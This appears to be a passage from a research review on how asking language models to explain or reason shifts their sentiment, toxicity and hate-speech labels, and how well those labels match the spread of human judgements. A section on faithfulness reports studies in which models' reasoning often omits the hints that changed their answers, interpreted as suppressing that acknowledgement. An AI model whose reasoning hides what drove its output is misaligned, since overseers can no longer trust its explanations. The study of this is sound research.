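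The method that Chegini and colleagues used to score texts as safe or unsafe works for any fixed list of labels. Several tokens can express the same label, such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) first adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict:

p(label) = probability of that label's tokens / probability of all permitted labels' tokens

If "Yes" has a probability of 50%, "yes" 10% and "No" 20%, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, then p(yes) is 60/80, or 75%.

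At least one commercial service returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so a label outside the top 20 seems to have no probability. Labels that begin with the same word, such as "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative", can't be told apart by their first token. Asking for a number from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) avoids that problem.

Numbered labels also have a probability-weighted mean:

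mean = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

The mode is the most likely label, and it doesn't show how likely that label or any other is. Temperature is the setting that controls randomness in a model's output. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the mode, and at one, it draws a label at random according to the probabilities.

### Sharpening in a five-point example

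Sharpening occurs when a model puts more of its probability on one label after writing out its reasoning, and it can change label counts in more than one way. The invented figures below show the model's label probabilities, in percent, for one mildly positive film review, without reasoning and after two different pieces of reasoning.

| | Very negative | Somewhat negative | Neutral | Somewhat positive | Very positive | Mean |
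|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 10 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 10 | 3.15 |
| Reasoning that settles on neutral | 0 | 5 | 80 | 15 | 0 | 3.10 |
| Reasoning that backs the leading label | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 3.90 |

When the reasoning settles on neutral, the mean falls by only 0.05, but the most likely label changes from "somewhat positive" to "neutral".

Suppose there are 200 reviews, 100 like this one and 100 mirror images of it, which have a mean of 2.85 under the label-only prompt. The next table gives the number of reviews with each label, or the expected number for random draws.

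| | Very negative | Somewhat negative | Neutral | Somewhat positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only, mode | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Label-only, random draw | 20 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 20 |
| Settles on neutral, mode | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Settles on neutral, random draw | 0 | 20 | 160 | 20 | 0 |
| Backs the leading label, mode | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Backs the leading label, random draw | 0 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 0 |

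The average over all 200 reviews is 3.0 in every row, so a researcher who published average sentiment would find no effect of reasoning, even though the neutral share varies widely from row to row.

Sharpening can evidently raise or lower the neutral share, so it can't by itself explain why GPT-3.5 moved towards neutral and GPT-4.1 moved away from it. At temperature zero, sharpening also leaves the written label unchanged unless the reasoning makes a different label the most probable.

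A narrow peak after one piece of reasoning doesn't mean that the model would always reach the same label, either. If it is 99% sure of "neutral" after one piece of reasoning and 99% sure of "somewhat positive" after another, most of the uncertainty has moved into the choice of reasoning. In terms of variance,

total variance = average variance after a given piece of reasoning + variance between the means that different pieces of reasoning lead to

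Measuring the first term takes one piece of reasoning per text. Measuring the second takes several.

### Judges that score text quality

The best measurements of sharpening come from model judges. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a brief explanation, and were meant to give the higher score to the answer that people preferred.

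When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on the RewardBench benchmark, the standard deviation of its probabilities averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the nine-point scale, that is a fall from about 0.8 points to 0.3. The standard deviation also fell for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.101 to 0.060, and in every other setting the researchers report for these two judges. The figures with explanations use only one explanation per answer, so they capture only the first term of the variance equation.

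The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, when the judges scored answers one at a time.

| Judge | Mode, with → without explanation | Mean, with → without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 84.0 | 87.4 → 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 → 72.2 | 72.7 → 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 → 62.7 | 63.8 → 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 → 66.0 | 64.6 → 75.2 |

Omitting the explanation helped the small judges much more when the researchers used the mean rather than the mode. Across all the scoring tests, including those that scored two answers side by side, the mean was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Based on the published accuracies, the mode was more accurate without one in 26 of 40, with two ties. Annotation projects normally store the mode, so the smaller differences for the mode are more relevant to them. GPT-4o's mode was slightly more accurate with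 an explanation.

The mean does better partly because it breaks ties. Without explanations, Llama's most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the preferred answer in 69% of those. Sharpening removes much of the extra information in the mean. Wang and colleagues attribute the harm from explanations to sharpening, at least for the small judges. However, they didn't vary sharpness separately from the explanations' other effects, and they tried only one prompt for each setting.

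Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same benchmark. They tested three small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. The largest, with four billion parameters, improved from about 79% to 90% accuracy with reasoning, averaged over the benchmark's four categories. Its verdicts were also more stable when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, made the worse answer longer or added irrelevant facts about the answers' supposed authors. Consistency across six such tests averaged 91% with reasoning and 85% without.

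The format of the judgement probably accounts for much of this disagreement. Jayarao and colleagues' judges chose between two answers, and Wang and colleagues also found that small judges usually needed an explanation when doing this. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, an explanation raised Llama's accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3% when it chose between two answers, but lowered it from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored each answer separately. The model and the questions were the same, so the subject matter can't explain the opposite effects.

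The kind of reasoning also differed, since Qwen3 was trained to reason before answering, whereas Wang and colleagues asked ordinary models for a short explanation. Jayarao and colleagues scored only the written verdict, so any loss of information in the probabilities didn't lower the score for reasoning.

Labelling a comment as toxic is more like scoring one answer than choosing between two. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, reasoning also produced small accuracy gains on safety, the category closest to toxicity, of 0.3, 0.1 and 3.5 points for the three models. For the largest model, a written rubric without reasoning raised safety accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning without the rubric raised it to 87.7%. The rubric described what a correct refusal contains and which refusals go too far. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgements depend on applying a specific policy,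 which a model can't work out by thinking for longer.

### The pull of a model's prior

A model's prior here is the set of labels it tends to give because of its training, whatever examples the prompt contains. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether examples with written reasoning could overcome a model's prior. They used 100 texts labelled for emotions such as joy and anger, and another 100 labelled for moral concerns such as care and loyalty. A text could have several labels. The six models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT families, are all old by current standards.

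To measure the prior, the researchers shuffled the examples in the prompt. A normal example had a text, an expert's reasoning about it and its human labels. A shuffled example combined these parts from different examples, so the prompt still showed the task and the format but not which labels suited which texts. The researchers then compared the model's labels under the normal prompt with its labels under the shuffled prompt and with the human labels.

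Shuffling the reasoning changed the smaller models' labels a lot but the larger models' labels only a little. Under the normal prompt, the larger models' labels were closer to their shuffled-prompt labels than to the human labels. Adding reasoning to the examples improved the smallest model's emotion labels but barely improved the larger models' labels on either task.

Some of that closeness is expected, because two runs of one model share the same tendencies and human annotators often disagree about emotions. But shared tendencies would also make a small model's two runs similar, so the contrast between small and large models is better evidence than the closeness alone.

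Later results are more favourable to reasoning on emotion labels. Huang and Wang used online comments from the same emotion dataset as Chochlakis and colleagues, but with 27 labels instead of seven broad groups. Switching reasoning on raised F1 for six of the seven models when the prompt had no examples, and for six of the seven when each model had its best number of examples. Examples reduced Magistral's gain from 16 points to 8.8.

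That is good reason not to apply the 2024 accuracy result to current reasoning models. But Huang and Wang didn't shuffle anything, so their results don't show whether those models rely less on their priors. A model could improve by using its prior better, for example by recalling what usually separates disappointment from sadness.

### Five candidate causes

Researchers have suggested several reasons why asking for an explanation might change labels, and more than one could apply to the same model. The table lists five, each with the prediction that would best distinguish it from the others.

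| Proposed cause | Prediction | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction changes how the model interprets the task | Labels shift even when the label comes first | Direct evidence of early shifts, but not of a changed interpretation |
| Reasoning commits the model to one line of argument | Different pieces of reasoning lead to different, confident labels | Direct evidence of sharpening; mixed evidence that it causes shifts |
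| Some labels are easier to defend | Labels move towards those with the simplest justifications | Conjecture |
| The model falls back on its prior | Labels given with reasoning match those given after shuffled examples | Direct evidence of strong priors, but not that explanations strengthen them |
| Safety training favours caution | Toxic labels rise, mostly in models with more safety training | Conjecture |

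One proposed cause is that asking for an explanation changes how the model interprets the task. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on model explanations, argues that the request may influence the decision itself. The order comparison on financial news supports this, since about half of GPT-4.1's loss on the clearest sentences appeared when the model gave the label first, before writing any explanation. GPT-3.5's move to neutral also came mainly from answer-first prompts.

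These two shifts went in opposite directions, so an instruction to explain can't have one fixed meaning for all models. The shifts may not even depend on the instruction being about explaining. The position paper also cites a finding that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower performance. A useful control would replace the justification with an equally long but irrelevant task, such as summarising the text in a sentence after labelling it. If the summary prompt moved the labels just as far, that would remove most of the support for the idea that the model interprets the task differently when it has to justify its label.

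Asking for an explanation may shift labels because the model commits to one line of argument as it writes. The narrower spread of the judges' scores and the confidence traces in safety classification both fit this account. It allows shifts in either direction, because the reasoning could settle on any label. But it can't explain changes under an answer-first prompt, where the model gives its label before writing any argument.

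If a label depends on which argument the model happens to start with, a majority vote over several attempts should cancel much of the effect. Guo and colleagues had models reason several times about whether each tweet was sarcastic and took the majority label. The shares below are calculated from the published accuracy and macro-F1, using the same algebra as before.

| Model | Direct answer | One piece of reasoning | Majority vote |
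|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | about 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86% | 63% | about 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 51% | about 40% |

Voting moved Gemma's share of "sarcastic" labels about halfway back to the share in its direct answers, as the commitment account predicts. Llama's share barely moved, so its reasoning must have favoured "sarcastic" fairly systematically. Qwen's share moved further from its direct answers. Arbitrary commitments could therefore explain part of Gemma's shift but not much of Llama's.

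Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a more precise design in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They let a model write the opening of its reasoning, generate several separate continuations from it, and compare the resulting judgements. If continuations of one opening agree with each other much more than with continuations of other openings, the opening has largely fixed the answer. They found that the models' judgements changed meaningfully during the reasoning on tasks such as deciding whether a patient needs a kidney test. Nobody seems to have applied this design to sentiment or toxicity labels.

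Asking for an explanation may push a model toward labels that are easier to defend. A model can justify "neutral" for nearly any film review by naming one strength and one weakness. In financial news, it can justify "positive" by presenting a routine fact as progress, as GPT-4o did with the property trust. This hypothesis fits both shifts in sentiment, but only because it is easy to decide afterwards which label was easier to defend. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure how easy each label is to defend before looking at the shift, for instance by having a model argue for every label and asking people to rate the arguments.

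Fact-checking offers some evidence against the simplest version, in which balanced labels are always the safe choice. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four model judges 150 claims whose evidence, according to the dataset, pointed both ways. The judges could answer "conflicting", and the prompt described that label in detail and demonstrated it three times. They still labelled 21% to 48% of the claims supported or refuted. When asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims they had wrongly decided. Xu mentions one possible reason, that training rewards confident guesses over admitting uncertainty, but doesn't test it.

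The idea that asking for an explanation returns a model to its prior works only if the model has one set of habits for labelling and another for labelling after an explanation. This is because a model given a label-only prompt and no examples already has little to go on except its training and the wording of the prompt, so it hasn't left its prior. If models do have two sets of habits, different models could shift in different directions.

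Chochlakis and colleagues' results suggest that the two sets of habits are fairly similar in larger models, so shifts in those models should be small. GPT-5.2's share of sarcastic labels was unchanged, as expected, but GPT-4.1's 12.7-point fall in neutral labels is too large to fit. The account also doesn't explain why reasoning brought three unrelated small models closer together on sarcasm. Researchers could test the account directly by adding a shuffled-example condition to an experiment on label shift.

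**Caution from safety training.** This account usually predicts that models will flag more texts when they have to explain. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that models looking for implicit hate speech were over-sensitive to texts about sensitive groups, and that their confidence scores clustered at the extremes. This is evidence about how much models flag, but it doesn't show what happens when they have to explain. Reasoning made Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B flag fewer texts as unsafe, the opposite of the usual prediction. Falcon-7B did flag more comments when it had to explain, but it flagged most harmless comments either way.

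"Caution" is also ambiguous. A cautious moderator might remove a borderline comment to protect its readers, or leave it up to avoid punishing its author. An explanation based on caution therefore fits either a rise or a fall in toxic labels unless it specifies which kind of caution it means. The most direct test would give the same prompts to one model before and after safety training and compare the shifts.

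### Why a plausible explanation isn't evidence of the cause

With an answer-first prompt, a model's explanation may not reveal what caused a shift, because it depends on the label the model has already written, and the model can often justify either label. For example, after labelling the comment "People who believe this should lose the vote" as toxic, a model can add that the comment would strip people of a basic right, or after labelling it as not toxic, that the comment contains no insult. Wang and colleagues suggest generating a separate rationale for each possible judgement, but when both rationales are convincing, neither shows why the model chose its label.

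Reasoning written before the label can be just as uninformative. In the shuffling experiment, two experts judged whether GPT-4o mini's reasoning was relevant and plausible. With normal examples, they found that it was for 99% of the moral texts and 95% of the emotion texts. With scrambled examples, the figures were still 81% and 89%. However, only 48% of the labels on the moral texts followed from the reasoning after scrambling, so more than half must have had some other source.

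An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the output. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested faithfulness by adding hints that could influence a model's answer. Twelve open reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour or one that appeared in the question's metadata. If a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

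The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that appealed to consistency, the share was 35.5% across all models. These rates depend on how acknowledgement is defined and detected. Young found that three methods applied to the same answers gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 points.

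A simpler keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing the acknowledgement, though a final answer might also omit the hint simply because it is short. Either way, the gap matters for annotation because researchers who use a reasoning model through a commercial service often see only the final answer and the justification in it.

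In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) used a different method to test explanations of sentiment labels on ordinary film reviews, which are quite unlike exam questions with planted hints. Each of ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models first labelled a review positive or negative. It then tried to flip its own label by changing as little of the text as possible, and labelled the edited review. If the label flipped, the researchers counted the edit as a faithful explanation, because the model had identified words that mattered to its decision.

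Across reviews and a second task on logical inference, the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. In one condition, the models first had to name the key reasons for their label and then edit those parts of the text. Their edits overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they flipped the label less often, which made them less accurate as explanations of the model.

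Some researchers think that tests like Young's are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint can shape a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't mention it. The researchers found some kinds of hint in the reasoning much more often when they sampled more replies, and took this as a sign that the written reasoning was incomplete rather than false. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that explanations help an observer predict what a model will do on other inputs. Raising the reasoning effort barely improved the explanations, with a small upward trend for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for GPT-5.2.

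A researcher auditing labels can reasonably judge explanations by whether they help predict the labels, and an explanation can meet that standard without being complete. Toxicity explanations are still difficult to test. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) points out that the usual tests change the words an explanation cites and check whether the label changes, which suits short lists of keywords better than free-form arguments. Comparing them with human explanations isn't a simple solution either, because people disagree about what makes a comment toxic and often can't trace their judgement to particular words.

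## Comparisons with the spread of human labels

People disagree about what is toxic, so a single reference label can hide a close vote. If three of five annotators call a comment hateful and two don't, majority voting labels it "hateful", just as if all five had agreed. A model that answers "not hateful" is then scored as wrong, even though two of the five annotators gave the same answer.

Another panel might also have voted differently. If 60% of all potential annotators would call the comment hateful, about 32% of randomly chosen panels of five would return a majority for "not hateful". When asking for an explanation flips a model's label on such a comment, the flip is about equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, so the change in accuracy is weak evidence of whether the new label is better.

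Majority voting can distort totals too. If three of the five annotators on each of 1,000 comments choose "hateful", 60% of the individual judgements are "hateful", but so are 100% of the majority labels. If only two of the five choose it, the figures are 40% and 0%.

Instead of keeping only the majority label, a dataset can record the share of annotators who chose each label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, calls a majority label "hard" and a distribution such as 67% hateful and 33% not hateful "soft". *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) recommends training models on soft labels, partly because earlier work on politeness found that annotators' demographics influence their labels, so disagreement often reflects real differences in perception. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, though, and soft labels preserve that too.

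### Two measures of disagreement

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025, published 2026) tests whether reasoning helps a model predict how human labels will divide. The model predicts the share of annotators who call a text hateful. If the actual share is *p*, the variance of the human labels is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.24 for a three-to-two split and 0.25 for an even one.

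Variance correlation is the correlation, across texts, between *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*). It is high when the model predicts more disagreement for texts on which people disagreed more. It does not depend on which label the majority chose, because shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance.

Distributional alignment is the average of |*p* − *q*|. Despite its name, it is a distance, so lower is better. With two labels, it equals the total variation distance for each text, averaged across texts.

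The invented example below has four comments and two models.

| Comment | Humans | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Clearly hateful | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Nearly harmless | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Clearly harmless | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Variance correlation | | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Distributional alignment | | 0.10 | 0.15 |

For Model A, the four distances are 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.10. Model A does better on both measures because Model B predicts disagreement where there is none. But on the disputed comment, Model B is exactly right and Model A is off by 30 points, so the ranking depends on how many disputed texts the test contains.

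### Hate speech, emotions and chatbot preferences

The texts came from the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of social media posts; GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled for emotion; and HelpSteer2, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers. Ni and colleagues turned the emotion labels into three yes-or-no questions, about positive, negative and ambiguous emotions, which gave them five datasets. From each they drew 1,000 random texts and another 200 with high disagreement. For each of those 200, the minority was at least two annotators and between a third and a half of everyone who labelled the text.

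The study compared three conditions: an ordinary chat model that answered directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a reasoning model built on the same base. It tested each condition at five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with and without five worked examples, and with two ways of obtaining a distribution, for a total of 60 setups.

One method of obtaining a distribution asked the model what percentage of annotators would choose a label. The other asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. Asking for the percentage came closer to the human split in 98% of comparisons on high-disagreement texts, so the main results use it. Both prompts told the model to consider why people might disagree. Both methods therefore asked the model to predict other people's labels, whereas an ordinary annotation prompt asks for the model's own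 label.

The table shows win rates, the percentage of 50 matched comparisons in which the first condition scored better. The derived figure comes from counting the published scores.

| Comparison | Variance correlation, random texts | Alignment, random texts | Alignment, high-disagreement texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, reasoning first vs direct | 64% (derived) | 72% | 70% |
| Reasoning models vs chat models | 40% | 62% | 18% |

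Prompting ordinary chat models to reason helped them match the share of human annotators who chose each label, both on random texts, where most annotators agree, and on texts that divided people. Reasoning models matched these shares fairly well on the random texts but badly on the divisive ones.

### What the win rates leave out

A win rate shows how often one condition did better, but not by how much. On high-disagreement texts without examples, reasoning first cut the distance for Llama 3.3 70B from 0.307 to 0.210 on positive emotions. For the 8B model on ambiguous emotions, it cut the distance only from 0.165 to 0.156, but each result counts as one win. The 50 comparisons are also weaker evidence than 50 separate experiments would be, because three of the five datasets come from the same collection and the same models were used on all five.

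The average distances on the emotion questions give a better idea of the effect's size. They cover the high-disagreement texts and all five model sizes.

| Emotion and prompt | Chat model, direct | Chat model, reasoning first | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no examples | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative, no examples | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous, no examples | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |
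| Positive, five examples | 0.233 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative, five examples | 0.227 | 0.234 | 0.260 |
| Ambiguous, five examples | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.283 |

Prompted reasoning brought the predictions three to six points closer to the human shares when the prompt had no examples, but made almost no difference when it did. Across all five datasets, asking for reasoning first did better in 24 of 25 comparisons without examples and 11 of 25 with them. The published 70% win rate averages these two results.

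Every high-disagreement text has a minority of at least a third, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.167. All 18 averages in the table are worse than that. A model can therefore improve its score on these texts just by moving every prediction towards the middle, without recognising which texts are disputed. This can't explain the whole benefit of prompted reasoning, because it would do badly on the random texts, where prompted reasoning also helped.

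The published scores reproduce the 18% win rate only if a reasoning model has to beat both of the chat model's results, with and without reasoning. If all three conditions were equally good, the reasoning models would win about a third of these comparisons, so the 18% should be compared with 33%, not 50%. Against direct answers alone, they won about half. Reasoning models were therefore worse than chat models prompted to reason, but not clearly worse than chat models that didn't reason.

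Ni and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, makes models worse at representing debatable ones, but their results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning itself because the poor performance came mostly from distilled models. Only the largest of their five reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made the other four, the distilled models, by training smaller models on R1's written output. On the high-disagreement texts, R1 did better in 5 of its 10 comparisons, some narrowly, and the distilled models did better in 4 of 40.

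To look for a cause, the researchers read 40 posts on which R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. In about 85% of cases, R1's reasoning treated the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's answers allowed for readers with different backgrounds. One post gloated about the reaction of "the left" to a Supreme Court retirement but contained no slur or profanity. R1 tended to predict near-unanimous "not hateful" votes for such posts. V3's predictions were usually less lopsided. As with Model B in the example, this would improve V3's predictions on disputed texts and worsen them on the rest, a pattern that sharpening could also produce.

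Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely changed the results significantly. The researchers did this by replacing the marker that ends the models' thinking with the word "Wait", once or twice.

### Repeated labels and trained classifiers

The ten-answer method is closer to what annotation projects do, because it collects labels. On high-disagreement texts about positive emotions, Llama 3.3 70B was given no examples, and its ten answers were off by 0.446 when it answered directly, about what a model would get by giving the same answer all ten times. Its answers were off by 0.400 when it reasoned first, and those of the reasoning model of the same size were off by 0.379.

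Reasoning evidently made the repeated labels somewhat more varied, presumably because it led to different labels in different runs. The 8B model went the other way, worsening from 0.274 to 0.341. Its 0.274 was slightly better than the 0.284 it scored when asked directly for a percentage, but all the other figures from repeated labeling are far worse than their direct-percentage equivalents. A researcher who has a model label each text ten times and treats the split as an estimate of human disagreement will usually underestimate that disagreement.

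Small classifiers trained on human labels did better than the language models. Ni and colleagues trained ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3 on 1,250 to 2,000 texts per source, each with at least four human labels. On the high-disagreement emotion texts, ModernBERT's distances were between 0.138 and 0.153, lower than every language model's on each question. On random hate speech posts, DeBERTa's variance correlation was 0.554, compared with 0.461 for the best language model. However, few projects have thousands of texts with several labels each.

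In a related experiment, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) separated the effect of written reasoning from that of the model that reads it and gives the answer. The task was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. The content of the reasoning accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy. Reasoning also brought the models' answer distributions closer to the human ones, but the researchers conclude that it is much better at determining the top answer than the probabilities of the alternatives.

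### Whether people's labels shift too

If people also changed their labels when asked to explain them, a shift in a model's labels might be a reasonable imitation of human behaviour rather than a defect. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) came close to testing this in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, where they gave people and models the same changes in instructions and measured how far the label distribution for each text moved.

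The model experiment covered offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion. Five open models labelled each text 100 times under each prompt. The baseline prompt told them to give only the label, with no justification, and one variant asked for the label "along with a justification", without saying which should come first. This request had a moderate effect on the label distributions, while changes to the label set, such as replacing words with a numerical scale, had a larger one. The experiment used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ but not in which direction, so the results don't show whether justified labels were more or less severe.

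People did only the offensiveness and emotion tasks, with a few of the instructions and about a tenth of the texts. Ten annotators labelled each text under each instruction, and each person saw only one version. Human label distributions differed from the baseline by 0.33 on average, and the models' by 0.22. This gap doesn't show that people were more sensitive, because two groups of ten people will differ noticeably even with identical instructions, while 100 model answers give a much steadier distribution. The standard deviation between cases is more informative. It was 0.04 for people and 0.16 for models, so the wording of the instruction affected the models' labels much more.

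Reversing the order of the labels, switching to a seven-point scale, using labels of different intensity and asking for a confidence score all significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings. Asking for a confidence score is the closest the study came to asking for a reason, because it also makes annotators reflect on their answer, but it had no significant effect on emotion labels. Li and colleagues never asked their human annotators to justify their labels, so the study can't show whether doing so would shift people's labels as it does models'.

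Other researchers asked people for reasons, but measured the reliability and speed of their ratings. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016) and a longer follow-up by Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, crowdworkers rated how relevant web pages were to a search and had to give a rationale for each rating. Over 10,000 judgements, requiring rationales made ratings more reliable, and experienced workers needed almost no extra time.

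Those findings concern quality and cost, not the distribution of ratings. If having to give a reason made every worker slightly stricter, agreement between workers could rise while the share of pages rated relevant fell. The gain in reliability also may not carry over to offensiveness ratings, because offensiveness is a more personal judgement than relevance to a search.

Existing datasets of human reasons for sentiment and hate speech labels don't measure whether giving reasons changes the labels people choose. *HateXplain* (2020) collected highlighted words as a benchmark for explainable classifiers. The annotators in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) marked the words that supported their own sentiment labels, to compare demographic groups. To measure this effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to label the same texts with or without giving reasons, and then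 compare the share of each label in the two groups.

The second of these datasets leaves out neutral sentences because a rationale for "neutral" is "ill-defined". Such a sentence may have no words to highlight. Annotators who must highlight evidence might therefore choose neutral less often, whereas those who write a free-text argument can defend neutral by weighing a strength against a weakness. If so, the form of the explanation would affect which way people's labels shift, and perhaps models' labels too. This is a guess, since annotators in that study could still choose "neutral" and nobody compared their choices with labels given without explanations.

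### The same label for different reasons

A model could match the distribution of human labels perfectly and still choose its labels for different reasons than the annotators did. The best evidence on how annotators' reasons vary comes from language inference, a different task from labelling sentiment or toxicity. That evidence can show how labels and reasons relate, but not how often toxicity annotators differ in their reasons.

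Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted more than 3,000 explanations into eight types of reasoning. In one item, annotators read that a woman is preparing dinner and judged the claim that she is making dessert. Two annotators pointed out that the text doesn't mention dessert, but they disagreed about what the labels required. One chose "neutral" because dessert is still possible, and the other chose "contradiction" because dinner is a different kind of food.

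Annotators who agreed on a label often gave different types of reasons for it. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked crowdworkers to explain the labels they chose, and Hong and colleagues tracked four annotators in that dataset. When all four gave the same label, two explanations used the same type of reasoning only 62% of the time. The figure was 54% when the four used all three labels, so agreement on the label was only weakly related to agreement on the reason. The gap was larger in the other dataset, where the figures were 76% when the annotators agreed and 50% when they used all three labels.

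Personal habit explains some of this. One crowdworker drew on general knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) found that reasons can change while labels stay the same. Its annotators judged the same statements against a text and then against an image. The researchers classified 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 391 pairs, the label stayed the same and the researchers could compare the reasons. The reasons had changed in 157 of those pairs (40%).

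Annotators could also agree on a toxicity label for different reasons. Two annotators might both call "People who believe this should lose the vote" toxic, one because it attacks a basic right and the other because it would drive people out of the discussion. They would probably disagree about a comment that did only one of these things. A codebook can settle such a disagreement if it states which reason counts, but the labels alone wouldn't show that the annotators' reasons differed.

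Models seem to offer less of this variety. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave models the same instructions as human annotators and treated each reply as a separate participant. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to the human ones, but with idiosyncratic judgements and patterns of disagreement. Their explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style. The explanations could still differ in their arguments, but a reviewer who reads a sample of them shouldn't take their similar style as a sign that people would agree.

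Giving a model varied explanations can bring its label probabilities closer to the spread of human labels. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o's label probabilities with the labels of 100 people per item. The average total variation distance was 0.289 with no explanations in the prompt. It fell to 0.223 when the prompt included four human annotators' labels and explanations, and to 0.226 when GPT-4o wrote the explanations for those labels. With one model-written explanation for each possible label and no human labels, the distance was 0.275. The same prompt increased Llama 3's distance from 0.284 to 0.310. Most of GPT-4o's improvement therefore depended on including the human labels in the prompt.

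## Effects on research findings and how to correct for them

Many published findings are comparisons, such as whether one forum is more toxic than another. Asking the model for an explanation can change the totals for every group without changing the conclusion, but if it changes labels in only one group, it can make the groups appear to differ when they don't.

### Two forums and two kinds of shift

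Suppose 10% of comments on a gardening forum and 20% on a football forum are toxic. With a label-only prompt, a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% on both forums. Asking for an explanation raises both rates by ten percentage points, to 90% and 15%.

| | Gardening forum | Football forum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Labelled toxic, label-only | 12.5% | 20% | 7.5 points |
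| Labelled toxic, with explanation | 22.5% | 30% | 7.5 points |

Both totals rise by ten points, but the gap stays the same. When a model has the same error rates in both groups,

measured gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true gap

and here the rates are 75 points apart under either prompt. A researcher who published the gap would report the same finding either way, but one who published a ratio would not. The football forum is truly twice as toxic as the gardening forum. It appears 1.6 times as toxic with the label-only prompt and 1.33 times as toxic with explanations.

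Real shifts in labels can also change the measured gap between groups. When Llama-3-8B reasoned before classifying texts as safe or unsafe, the difference between its true positive and false positive rates fell from 56.6 to 47.0 points. A true gap of ten points between groups would have appeared as 5.7 points without reasoning and 4.7 with it. Both figures understate the gap but have the correct sign, as they always will if the error rates are equal across groups and the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate.

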